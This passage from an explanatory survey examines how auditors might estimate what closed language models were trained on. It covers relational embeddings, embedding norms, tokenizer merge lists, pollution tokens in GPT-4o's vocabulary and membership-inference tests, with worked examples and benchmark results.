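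The test was also easier than a real audit in two ways. First, GPT-J and the larger OLMo model are about the same size. The threshold was much higher in the smaller OLMo model, which suggests that the number of co-occurrences needed for a good LRE depends on model size. If larger models need fewer, a forest trained on a 7-billion-parameter model would overestimate counts for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Second, Merullo and colleagues knew how many tokens each model was trained on and scaled the estimates by the ratio of the two totals. For a closed model, an auditor may know only that the total exceeds 10 trillion tokens, and any error in the total causes a proportional error in the estimated count.

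Individual predictions varied widely. These examples come from the forest trained on OLMo and tested on GPT-J:

| Subject | Object counted | Predicted | True count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2 times too low |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 | 1.5 times too high |
| Will Smith | Caroline Bright (his mother) | 59 | 48 | 1.2 times too high |
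| Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 times too high |
| Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.7 times too low |
| Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 times too low |

The last two rows estimate the same number but differ by a factor of 44. Averaging over several subjects with the same object might reduce this kind of error. Australia has hundreds of landmarks to average over, but Diana had only two sons. The geometric mean of the two estimates for her is about 870, still 31 times too low.

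Merullo and colleagues report that predictions were better for relations similar to those the forest was trained on, particularly those involving countries. The predictions may therefore depend partly on signs that the answer is a country, since countries nearly always have high counts. Such signs would help little with an obscure person or a disputed event. Merullo and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the method alone and suggest combining it with others.

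### Newer and larger models

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It compares the faithfulness of LREs for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B with document counts from the model's training data. The rank correlation was 0.46 for subject-object co-occurrence counts, 0.57 for object counts and 0.14 for subject counts.

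These figures are lower than those of Merullo and colleagues, and co-occurrence is no longer the best predictor. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality and used a somewhat different set of relations. With 28 relations, the 95% interval around 0.46 is also wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The result supports a link between frequency and linear structure, but a weaker one than a value of 0.82 would imply.

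Their results also help to explain the problem with the Princess Diana example. For the relation between a person and their mother, faithfulness was only 0.07, meaning the LRE's answer almost never matched the model's. Both LRE scores consider only the first token of an answer, and 61% of the mothers' names in the dataset share their first token with another. For "Princess Diana", that token is probably "Princess", which is weak evidence of how often her full name occurred.

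Rohweder and colleagues argue that faithfulness depends largely on how readily a model associates the answer with the subject before the question mentions any relation. They estimated what each model would associate with a name after the neutral prompt "is known for", and checked how highly the model's answer ranked. In OLMo 3 7B, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. A city's country is prominent in this sense, while a footballer's mother usually is not, however often she appears in the training text. Two facts that appear equally often in the training data could therefore receive very different scores.

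They tested this explanation on seven models, including Qwen3.8 27B, and the correlation was positive in all of them (0.43 to 0.74). But they compared faithfulness with training counts only for OLMo 3. Nobody appears to have repeated the count predictions on a newer or larger model. The obstacle is the scarcity of large models with published training data rather than computing power, since all the measurements on the seven models took about 35 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

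*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) also suggests that linear structure reflects more than frequency. Mehri and Schütze gave the answers to known relations arbitrary new labels, so that places in Europe became "crab" and places in Asia "zebra". They trained eleven models on some of the places and tested them on the rest. The models did better on relations whose original answers a simple linear classifier could read from the hidden states, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. After controlling for the frequency of the subjects and three other properties, the correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82, whereas they should have been close to zero if linear structure merely recorded how often the subjects occurred. Mehri and Schütze did not control for how often the two names occur together, however, so that could still have a strong effect.

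### The frequency of single tokens

Weights also contain information about how often individual tokens occurred, particularly in the *output embeddings*. These are lists of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into probabilities. If *E*(*w*) is the list for token *w* and **h** is the final hidden state, the probability of *w* is:

*P*(*w*) = exp(*E*(*w*) · **h**) / Σ exp(*E*(*v*) · **h**)

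The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Taking the logarithm and averaging over many passages gives:

average log *P*(*w*) = *E*(*w*) · **h̄** − *C*

Here **h̄** is the average hidden state, and *C* is the same for every token. Training pushes the model to predict common tokens more often, so their output embeddings must give higher scores with **h̄**. A token that scores 2.3 higher than another is about ten times as probable in a typical context.

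Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, tested this on GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J. A linear function of the output embeddings explained 86% to 89% of the variation in the logarithm of the average probabilities the models predicted on Wikipedia passages, which are not frequencies in the training data. They also estimated token frequencies from 14.3 billion tokens of the Pile and compared them with the output embeddings of Pythia models at different stages of training. The same kind of relation appeared very early, before most of the weights had moved far towards their final values.

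An auditor of a closed model doesn't have the frequencies needed to fit such a function. The auditor could average the model's predictions over a sample of text, but the result would depend on the sample. If the text came from Wikipedia, for example, the model would predict words typical of an encyclopedia.

Another approach uses only the length, or *norm*, of each token's list. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, tried this on four models with open weights and undisclosed data. To show what zero exposure looks like, they used spare vocabulary entries that no text can ever use. Qwen3.8 27B has 243 such entries. The median norm of their input embeddings, the lists that represent tokens as the model reads them, is 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

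They then examined the 256 tokens that stand for single bytes, the units in which computers store text. Thirteen of these bytes cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. In all four models, these thirteen had norms far below those of trained tokens, while the bytes that occur only in non-English letters and other special characters all had norms in the normal range. This is good evidence that norms can separate tokens a model never read from those it read often. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, had already used low norms to find under-trained tokens. The method works partly because many developers use weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights unless training pushes them back. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, about 936 tokens have very low norms and probably never occurred in training, according to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*.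 Most of them are reserved for special purposes.

Norms work much less well for estimating a positive count. In Qwen3.8 27B, the median norm rises only from 0.78 to 1.11 as the estimated frequency increases about 30,000-fold, and it falls again for the most common tokens, so a moderately common token and a very common one can have the same norm. Zhang and colleagues compared frequencies inferred from norms with their own estimates from public text, using the median for about 110 byte tokens. The two agreed within a factor of 1.1 for one model and 4 for Qwen3.8 27B, but differed by factors of about 50 and 60 for the other two. Even in Qwen3.8 27B, the rank correlation among these tokens was only 0.10, so the norms hardly helped to rank individual tokens by frequency.

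The relation between output norm and token frequency also has to be worked out separately for each model. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that in an early version of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, output norms rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the tokens with the largest output norms in GPT-2 are rare.

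Even an exact token count would have the same weakness as counting one name alone. Many names are also split into several tokens that appear in unrelated words.

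## Estimates read from a released tokenizer

Developers often publish a closed model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, even when they keep the weights and training data secret. Customers pay by the token, and the tokenizer lets them work out the cost of a request in advance. A tokenizer is learned from text, usually by an algorithm called *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), so it reflects which strings were common in that text. An auditor can study it without querying the model.

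### How merges record frequency

BPE first splits the text into words and each word into bytes (for plain English, one byte per letter). It then counts every pair of adjacent tokens, joins the most common pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats these two steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. Suppose the whole text consists of "the" six times, "hen" three times and "then" twice.

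| Merge | Count at that point | Most common rival |
|---|---|---|
| h + e | 11 | t + h, 8 |
| t + he | 8 | he + n, 5 |
| he + n | 3 | the + n, 2 |
| the + n | 2 | none |

The released tokenizer lists the merges in order but not their counts. An outsider can tell from this list that "h" and "e" were adjacent at least as often as "t" and "h". Tokens are usually numbered in the order they were created, so low-numbered tokens tend to be common strings.

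The first token the algorithm creates in the toy text, "he", is an exception, because after all four merges every "he" has become part of a longer token. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, call such tokens intermediate merge residues. Their low numbers reflect how common the strings were during merging, not how often the finished tokenizer produces the tokens.

### From merges to a mixture

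Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the order of merges to estimate what share of a tokenizer's training text came from each language or type of source. The auditor needs sample text from each category. Let α*ᵢ* be the unknown share of category *i*, and let *cᵢ*(*p*) be how often pair *p* occurs in an equal-sized sample of that category after all earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged pair *m* at this step, then *m* was at least as common in the mixture as any other pair *p*:

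Σ α*ᵢ* *cᵢ*(*m*) ≥ Σ α*ᵢ* *cᵢ*(*p*)

Each merge gives one such inequality for every rival pair. With two categories, you can solve the inequalities by hand. In this invented example, a share α of the text is code and the rest is English, and the tokenizer merged the pairs in the order shown.

| Pair | Count in English sample | Count in code sample |
|---|---|---|
| space + space | 2 | 50 |
| t + h | 30 | 10 |
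| semicolon + new line | 0 | 40 |
| i + n | 26 | 12 |

Comparing each pair with the next gives three inequalities:

- 2(1 − α) + 50α ≥ 30(1 − α) + 10α, so α is at least 0.412.
- 30(1 − α) + 10α ≥ 40α, so α is at most 0.5.
- 40α ≥ 26(1 − α) + 12α, so α is at least 0.481.

Code therefore made up between 48.1% and 50% of the text. The other comparisons between these pairs do not narrow the range further.

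A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and the inequalities usually conflict slightly because the auditor's samples are not the original text. Hayase and colleagues therefore let each inequality be violated by some amount and choose the shares that minimize the total violation. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software can solve exactly. Because the full version can have tens of billions of inequalities, they start with a few, solve the problem, add the inequalities that the solution violates, and repeat until there are no more to add.

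The accuracy of these estimates was measured on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of text. With ten languages, the typical error in a language's estimated share of the data was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 for random guessing. With five types of mostly English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers), the error was larger, about 1.3 points, because these types have much of their vocabulary in common.

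In these tests, the samples came from the same collections as the tokenizer's training text. When Hayase and colleagues instead used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose more than 100-fold, to about 1.7 points. An auditor of a closed model is closer to the second situation, but an error of 1.7 points is still small enough to distinguish a mostly English corpus from a multilingual one.

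### Mixtures behind commercial tokenizers

The commercial tokenizers that Hayase and colleagues studied came with models that are now old. The researchers estimated that the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 62.6% code and 3.2% non-English. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, an estimated 39% of the text was non-English, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1% of the total. Code made up an estimated 57.5% of the text for the tokenizer that Anthropic used in its first two generations of Claude.

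Meta published the mixture of data sources used to train its first Llama model, and the estimates from the model's tokenizer are very different from that mixture.

| Source | Reported share of the model's data | Estimated share of the tokenizer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl and C4) | 82% | 11.3% |
| Books | 4.5% | 23.1% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 8% |

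The estimated share of books is five times too high. This cannot be explained by the estimates for web pages, books and Wikipedia covering only English. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text from the model, with more books because their vocabulary is more standard. Estimation error may also contribute, since they estimated that every tokenizer they studied was trained partly on books, including 15.4% for GPT-2's, whose training data did not explicitly include any. In either case, an auditor who used the tokenizer estimates for the model's training data would have been badly wrong about its shares of books and web pages.

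### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

A mixture gives the share of Chinese text but not the frequency of any Chinese phrase. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, tried to estimate that frequency for particular phrases. Chinese speakers had noticed that GPT-4o's vocabulary contained slogans from gambling and pornography sites. A panel of experts labelled all of its tokens with more than two Chinese characters and classified 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted: 459 from online gambling, 219 from adult content and 95 from other categories, such as unauthorised game servers. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens.

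These are shares of the vocabulary. To estimate shares of the text from a vocabulary, Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed PoCTrace. They trained tokenizers on open corpora, plotted the logarithm of each token's frequency against the logarithm of its number in the vocabulary, and fitted a straight line through the middle of the points. The line converts a token's number in another vocabulary into an estimated frequency. Two more lines, near the top and bottom of the points, give a range.

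When the researchers estimated frequencies in the Pile, C4 or ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, from one of the other corpora, their range contained the true frequency at least 96% of the time. For Dolma, it did so only 60% to 69% of the time. The researchers also estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4, a multilingual version of C4, was polluted, which is about 1.5 times the true share of 2.14%. Their estimates for individual categories were less reliable.

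For GPT-4o, they chose the Chinese name of a Japanese adult film actress, which is token 185,946. Using the line, they estimated the name's share of the training data at 0.000085%. They divided this by the name's share of the text on web pages that mention her, and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of the training data. When they added such pages to the Pile at a rate of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

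This shows that 0.5% is a possible explanation, but OpenAI has not released the data needed to check it. The Pile is mostly English, and the same share of such pages could produce a different token number in a more multilingual corpus. The paper sometimes describes the 0.5% as a share of all the training data and sometimes as a share of the Chinese part. Chinese is not among the eight most common foreign languages in Hayase and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4o, so its share was probably below 1.4%. If so, the two readings differ by a factor of more than 70.

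Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". Most of this difference seems to come from the name's length, because their formula weights each token by its size in bytes, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. The greeting is token 188,633, so the fitted line would give both almost the same number of occurrences.

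### Quantile-guided density estimation

In August 2026, some of the same researchers published a more general method, *quantile-guided density estimation* (QGDE), which applies to any token in a BPE vocabulary (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*). Like PoCTrace, QGDE assumes that the relation between a token's number and its frequency is similar across corpora. The researchers tested this assumption with tokenizers trained on different languages. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, English and French scored 0.99, and predictions from English to Japanese and Chinese scored about 0.8.

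Tokens with similar numbers can still differ a lot in frequency, and a single line ignores this spread. QGDE fits several lines to the known tokens:

log *r* = *a*τ + *b*τ log *t*

Here *t* is the token's number, *r* is its share of all tokens in the text, and τ is the fraction of known tokens that lie below the line. QGDE chooses the set of lines that passes close to the most known tokens. With three lines, the best choice was τ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Adding lines stopped helping at about 14.

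Each line gives a candidate share for the target token. QGDE gives a candidate more weight if many known tokens with similar numbers have shares close to it, then takes the weighted average of the candidates' logarithms. Suppose three lines give 1, 2 and 4 occurrences per million tokens, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average of the base-2 logarithms is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, so the estimate is 2 to the power 0.7, or about 1.6 per million.

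This calculation uses no information about the target token except its number, so two tokens with neighbouring numbers get almost the same estimate, even if one is a common word and the other is a merge residue that rarely occurs.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested QGDE on tokenizers trained on equal mixtures of four languages or four domains, and varied the known text used to fit the lines. The table gives the error with 14 lines and the average error across versions with 3 to 14 lines.

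| Known text used for fitting | Average error, 3 to 14 lines | Error with 14 lines |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Four languages, one making up 70% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| One domain | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Four domains, one making up 70% | 8.4% | 4.5% |

Zhang, Ren and colleagues highlight an error of 3.00%, which came from an equal mixture of the four languages and 11 lines. The lowest error, 2.76%, came from a 70% French mixture and 13 lines. Fitting on a single domain worked worst for code, where the average error was 24%. An auditor who doesn't know what the hidden corpus contains should therefore use a varied set of known texts and many lines.

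These percentages probably give the error in the logarithm of a token's share of the text, divided by that logarithm, so an error of 3% does not mean that the estimated count is within 3% of the true one. Zhang, Ren and colleagues usually call the measure "mean relative error", but in one test they label it "mean relative log-ratio error", which suggests this reading. For a token that makes up one millionth of the text, the natural logarithm of its share is −13.8. An error of 3% in that logarithm is about 0.41, or a factor of 1.5 in the count, and an error of 15% is a factor of about 8. This reading also fits the method better, because an estimate based only on a token's number could not be within 3% of the true count when tokens with neighbouring numbers have very different counts.

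Zhang, Ren and colleagues ran a more realistic test on the tokenizer of SmolLM, a small open model whose public training corpus was 87.3% educational web pages, 11.1% synthetic text and 1.6% Python code. They fitted the lines on other corpora of roughly similar types. QGDE's error was 5.7% to 5.8%, which means an estimate for a one-in-a-million token was off by a factor of about 2.2. PoCTrace, which uses a single line, had errors of 14% to 20%. Copying the share of the token at the same position in the known corpus gave errors of 7.7% to 10.5%, so much of QGDE's accuracy comes from the shape of the curve, which is similar for all these corpora.

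### Testing whether a website was included

Rare tokens can also provide evidence that a particular collection of text was included. Membership inference usually tests the model itself, but Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) applied it to tokenizers in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*. They give the example of "davidjl", a string from a Reddit user's data that became a token in OpenAI's vocabularies. A tokenizer takes much less compute to reproduce than a model. The researchers trained 96 tokenizers, with 200,000 tokens each, in about two and a quarter hours.

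*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, October 2026) presents a stronger test and explains why rare tokens matter. In a simplified model of BPE, a string becomes a token only if its count exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and a string occurs 950 times outside a certain website and 80 times on it. The string becomes a token only if the tokenizer's training text includes the website. A string that occurs 50,000 times elsewhere becomes a token either way, so its presence in the vocabulary is no evidence about the website.

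Jain and colleagues test whether a tokenizer's training text included a particular website. They train 8 to 20 tokenizers of their own on random halves of a pool of websites, and treat a token as rare if few of these tokenizers have it in their vocabularies. They then split the site's text with the target tokenizer and compare the proportion of rare tokens with the proportion they get from their own tokenizers that were trained without the site. An unusually high proportion suggests that the target's training text included the site.

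Both studies used 4,133 websites from C4, half of them in the target tokenizer's training text. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, Jain and colleagues' test had an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.771 for the best method of Tong and colleagues. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 36.8% of the sites in the training text, compared with 34.6% for the older method. With 80,000 tokens, its AUC fell to 0.750, and it detected slightly fewer sites than the older method at the same false positive rate.

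The order of merges is very informative about mixtures, but Tong and colleagues' test based on it did no better than chance here, with an AUC of 0.495. One website hardly changes the ranking of common pairs, although it can push a rare string over the threshold.

These results are probably optimistic for commercial tokenizers. In the C4 experiment, an average website made up about 0.05% of the training pages, and its share of a larger and more varied collection would be much smaller. Tong and colleagues found that their method worked best on the largest sites, with an AUC of 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200 pages. The auditor must also know how the developer trained the tokenizer and have text similar to its training text. Even a correct result only shows that the training text included the site, not how often that text stated any fact.

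### Text that the tokenizer and the model do not share

Developers often reuse a tokenizer for years. GPT-4 has the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 has the same one as GPT-4o, so GPT-5's tokenizer contains no information about text written after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Some tokenizers are partly copied from another company's. Llama 3's first 100,000 merges come from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and Meta added another 27,744, mainly for languages other than English. An early OLMo model used a tokenizer trained on the Pile, but Ai2 trained the model on Dolma. An auditor who analysed that tokenizer would have estimated the composition of the Pile instead of Dolma.

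Even a new tokenizer may have been trained on a small sample. DeepSeek trained its tokenizer on 24 gigabytes of text, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues. That is about 0.2% of the size of Dolma. Developers may also filter the model's training data more strictly than the tokenizer's. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repeat tokens, it succeeded with 96% of ordinary Chinese tokens but only 54% of polluted ones. The researchers suggest that the polluted tokens appeared in pretraining but not in later stages. OpenAI may instead have removed much of the spam after training the tokenizer, in which case the estimate of 0.5% would be too high for the model.

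Some entries in a merge list do not reflect frequency. The first 1,395 merges in Google's Gemma tokenizer join blank characters and seem to have been inserted by hand, so Hayase and colleagues removed them before their analysis.

Developers can also withhold the tokenizer, as Anthropic did with Claude 3. Or they could publish only the vocabulary, since a BPE tokenizer can work without its merge list, as *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out. To hide the merges, they would also have to renumber the tokens, because Hayase and colleagues show that the merges can be reconstructed from a vocabulary listed in order of creation.

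### Facts that have no token

The main limitation in estimating a fact's frequency this way is that the vocabulary contains hardly any facts. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before they merge anything, so "Princess Diana" cannot be a single token however often it occurs. Chinese has no spaces between words, which is why GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary includes whole names and slogans. Even there, a token for a name gives a count for the name alone, because the tokenizer doesn't record which words occurred together.

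A word's absence from the vocabulary doesn't help much either. It implies only that the word was no more common in the tokenizer's text than the last merged pair, and this limit is very high. PoCTrace's frequency estimate for token 185,946, near the end of GPT-4o's vocabulary, was slightly under one in a million. If that is roughly right, a word too rare to have its own token could still occur millions of times in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

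An auditor can learn more about large categories and conspicuous phrases. A tokenizer can show that its training text was about 40% non-English, that the text included a lot of code, or that gambling slogans were common enough to become tokens. These findings are strongest when the tokenizer is new and the developer's description of the data matches them.

The estimated shares can also improve counts from open corpora. Suppose a name occurs 5 times per billion bytes in open English text and 200 times in open French text, and the tokenizer's training text was 50% English and 3% French. English would then contribute 2.5 occurrences per billion bytes of the mixture and French would contribute 6, so a count from an English-only corpus such as Dolma would miss most of them. The combined estimate applies to a corpus with that mixture of languages and doesn't account for any later filtering or repetition.

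## Membership inference: how the tests work and how accurate they are

Most membership inference tests examine the model itself, not its tokenizer. The auditor gives the model a text and computes a score that should differ between texts in the training data, called *members*, and texts outside it, called *non-members*. The auditor then uses a cutoff to classify the text as one or the other. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genetics, where researchers used a DNA database's published statistics to work out whether a particular genome was in it.

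### Scores from token probabilities

Training makes the tokens of the training text more probable, so a model should give higher probabilities to the tokens of a member than to those of a similar non-member. The simplest score is the *loss*:

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *x* is a text of *n* tokens, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A low loss *L* suggests that the text was in the training data. Some papers use perplexity, which is exp(*L*) and ranks texts in the same order.

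Loss is an imperfect sign of membership because it also depends on how predictable the text is. A recipe full of stock phrases has a low loss even if the model was never trained on it, and a training text full of rare names can have a high loss. Several other scores are meant to correct for this.

The zlib score is *L*(*x*)/*z*(*x*), where *z*(*x*) is the size of the text in bytes after compression with zlib. Repetitive text compresses well, so dividing by a small *z*(*x*) makes such text look less like a member.

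Min-K% averages log *p* over only the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, on the theory that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities. A higher average suggests that the text was in the training data.

A reference score compares the model with a second one that was probably not trained on the text:

*L*ref(*x*) − *L*(*x*)

If a text is easy for every model to predict, both losses are low and the difference between them is small. For example, suppose each word in "Harry thanked his quiet gardener" is one token, and the two models give the words these probabilities.

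| Word | Tested model | Logarithm | Reference model | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| thanked | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| his | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| quiet | 0.005 | −5.30 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| gardener | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Average | | −3.36 | | −3.96 |

The loss is 3.36. zlib turns the sentence's 32 characters into 40 bytes because its fixed overhead outweighs any saving on a text this short. The zlib score is therefore 3.36/40 = 0.084. With *k* = 40, Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the two least probable words, "quiet" and "Harry", and gives −4.95. The reference score is 3.96 − 3.36 = 0.60, so the tested model makes each word about 1.8 times as probable as the reference model does, on average. These scores become evidence only when the auditor compares them with the scores of texts known to be non-members.

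In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of the model's average uncertainty about the next token, because a low loss is weak evidence of membership where only one continuation was plausible. They report that this improves average AUC by up to 3.5% over earlier scores, but in some of their benchmarks, members and non-members come from different years.

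### Tests that need only text

All of these scores require the probability of every token in a text the auditor supplies, so a list of the few most likely tokens is not enough. Two other methods use the generated text instead.

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the first half of a text and sample 50 or 100 completions. They compare each completion *o* with the true ending *s*:

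Coverage = (tokens of *s* in a run of at least *L* tokens that also occurs in *o*) / (tokens of *s*)

Suppose the true ending is "walked slowly down to the frozen lake", one completion is "ran down to the frozen river", and *L* is 3. The shared run "down to the frozen" covers four of the true ending's seven words, for a coverage of 0.57. Hallinan and colleagues use the highest coverage among the completions, since a model is unlikely to reproduce much of a non-member by accident. Sampling more completions improves the result.

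He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, try to recover the missing probabilities with a method called PETAL. They give the model the true text up to each position, let it generate one token, and measure how similar in meaning that token is to the true one. If the text continues with "quiet" and the model generates "silent", "quiet" was probably a likely choice too. A straight line converts similarity into an estimated probability:

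log *p* ≈ α + β × similarity

The method fits α and β on GPT-2 XL, an old open model whose probabilities anyone can compute, and then calculates perplexity from the estimates. Using a line fitted on another model is reasonable, since the slope was between 3.47 and 3.83 in four quite different models. The method needs one query per token of text.

PETAL was almost as accurate as perplexity, which is computed from the model's true probabilities. Over seven parts of the Pile, PETAL's AUC for Pythia-6.9B averaged 0.67, against 0.70 for perplexity. PETAL's AUC ranged from 0.54 on ordinary web pages to 0.87 on computer code.

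### Old members and new non-members

Early evaluations of membership inference on large models often reported AUCs of about 0.8, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Many of them used non-members that were newer than the members. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Models released between those dates can't have been trained on the newer articles, but a test can score well just by responding to new names and events.

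*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) reports that classifiers that used only the date or style of a text, without using the model at all, performed as well as some published tests.

Hallinan and colleagues' results for GPT-4 show the same problem. On an updated version of WikiMIA, n-gram coverage had an AUC of 0.84. The AUC fell to 0.57 on a harder benchmark they built, in which each non-member was a recent version of the same article as a member. When members and non-members both came from the Pile, the AUC was 0.53 or 0.54 for the Pythia models. GPT-4 is an old model, but the drop comes from the choice of non-members and would be a concern with any model.

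### OLMo-Detect

The most careful benchmark so far is *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026). It uses Ai2's OLMo 2 models because Ai2 released the data for every stage of their training: pretraining, mid-training on selected high-quality text, and post-training, which turns the model into an assistant.

Shi and colleagues collected about 217,000 tokens of members and as many of non-members for each of nine types of text. The non-members came from the same sources as the members, either from data set aside for testing or from text that Ai2 had not used. Where Ai2 had applied a quality cutoff, they took members from just above it and non-members from just below it, so that the two groups would barely differ in quality.

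Shi and colleagues then searched the training corpus for every 13-token sequence in each candidate non-member and rejected any candidate with 20% or more of its sequences in the corpus. The remaining candidates had an average overlap of 5.31%. Finally, they used a search algorithm to choose members that matched the non-members in number, length, word frequencies and, where available, date. As a check, they trained a classifier on word counts alone. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every type of text, so word counts could no longer distinguish members from non-members.

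They ran 18 tests on this benchmark, 15 that need no labelled examples and three that learn from known members or non-members. The best test of each kind had an average AUC of 0.68. The best of the 15 was the zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest tests. Min-K% scored 0.66, plain perplexity scored 0.65, and the average across the 15 was 0.58. The best of the three trained tests fell from 0.68 to 0.61 on types of text it had not been trained on.

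Results were worst for pretraining text, which contains most facts. No method averaged an AUC above 0.61 on it. The zlib score had an AUC of 0.59 for pretraining text, compared with 0.78 for mid-training and 0.67 for post-training. The difference has more to do with the kind of text than with the training stage. The next table gives the average AUC of the better methods for some of the texts, with the number of times each member occurred in the training data.

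| Text | Stage | Copies | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | Pretraining | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| Web pages on mathematics | Pretraining | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| General web pages | Pretraining | 9.00 | 0.62 |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | Mid-training | 6.00 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K, a set of school maths problems | Mid-training | 6.00 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a chatbot | Post-training | 2.00 | 0.62 |
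| GSM8K problems with worked solutions | Post-training | 1.25 | 0.90 |

Stack Overflow posts and GSM8K problems both occurred six times, but the AUC was 0.61 for the posts and 0.88 for the problems. General web pages occurred nine times but were harder to detect than worked solutions that occurred 1.25 times. Ranking these texts by AUC would therefore not have ranked them correctly by how often they occurred.

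The tests were more accurate on larger models. For the better methods that need no labels, the average AUC rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, but by only 0.01 more at 32 billion. Shi and colleagues checked some of the results on OLMo 3 and on three models from outside the OLMo family. On web text, every method scored within 0.04 of its result on an OLMo 2 model of similar size.

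They also built a mismatched version of the benchmark by keeping the non-members and drawing new members at random, matching only the number of texts and tokens. One method's AUC changed by 0.42. For web pages on mathematics, the mismatch raised perplexity's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the zlib score's by 0.31. An auditor with badly chosen non-members could therefore get a convincing false result or miss a real one, and could not tell in advance which was more likely.

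### The strongest known attack

The tests in OLMo-Detect are cheap, so their weak results might reflect the methods and not the models. Hayes and colleagues investigated this with the *likelihood ratio attack* (LiRA), one of the strongest known tests. It requires training many reference models on random halves of a pool of text. For any text *x*, about half of these models were trained on it and half were not, which gives two distributions of loss. The score compares how well each distribution explains the loss *ℓ* of the model under test:

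Λ(*x*) = *p*(*ℓ* | *x* in training) / *p*(*ℓ* | *x* not in training)

Because each text serves as its own comparison, its difficulty largely cancels out. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on parts of C4, and used 128 reference models for each test. Using 256 instead improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

With a single pass over the data and the usual ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the AUC never reached 0.7. It did not rise steadily with model size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for one with 489 million and 0.553 for the largest. When a small model was trained with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

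Many training texts had close to an even chance of being correctly identified, and the result for a given text could change when Hayes and colleagues retrained the model with the data in a different order. Texts used late in training were easier to detect than those used early.

Hayes and colleagues regard these figures as an upper limit on what weaker tests can achieve in the same setting. The limit may not hold for today's largest models, which have far more parameters than any in their study, and they found that detection became easier as models grew if the amount of data stayed the same. But an outsider could not run LiRA on such a model, because that would require training dozens of comparable models on similar data.

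### Membership is not frequency

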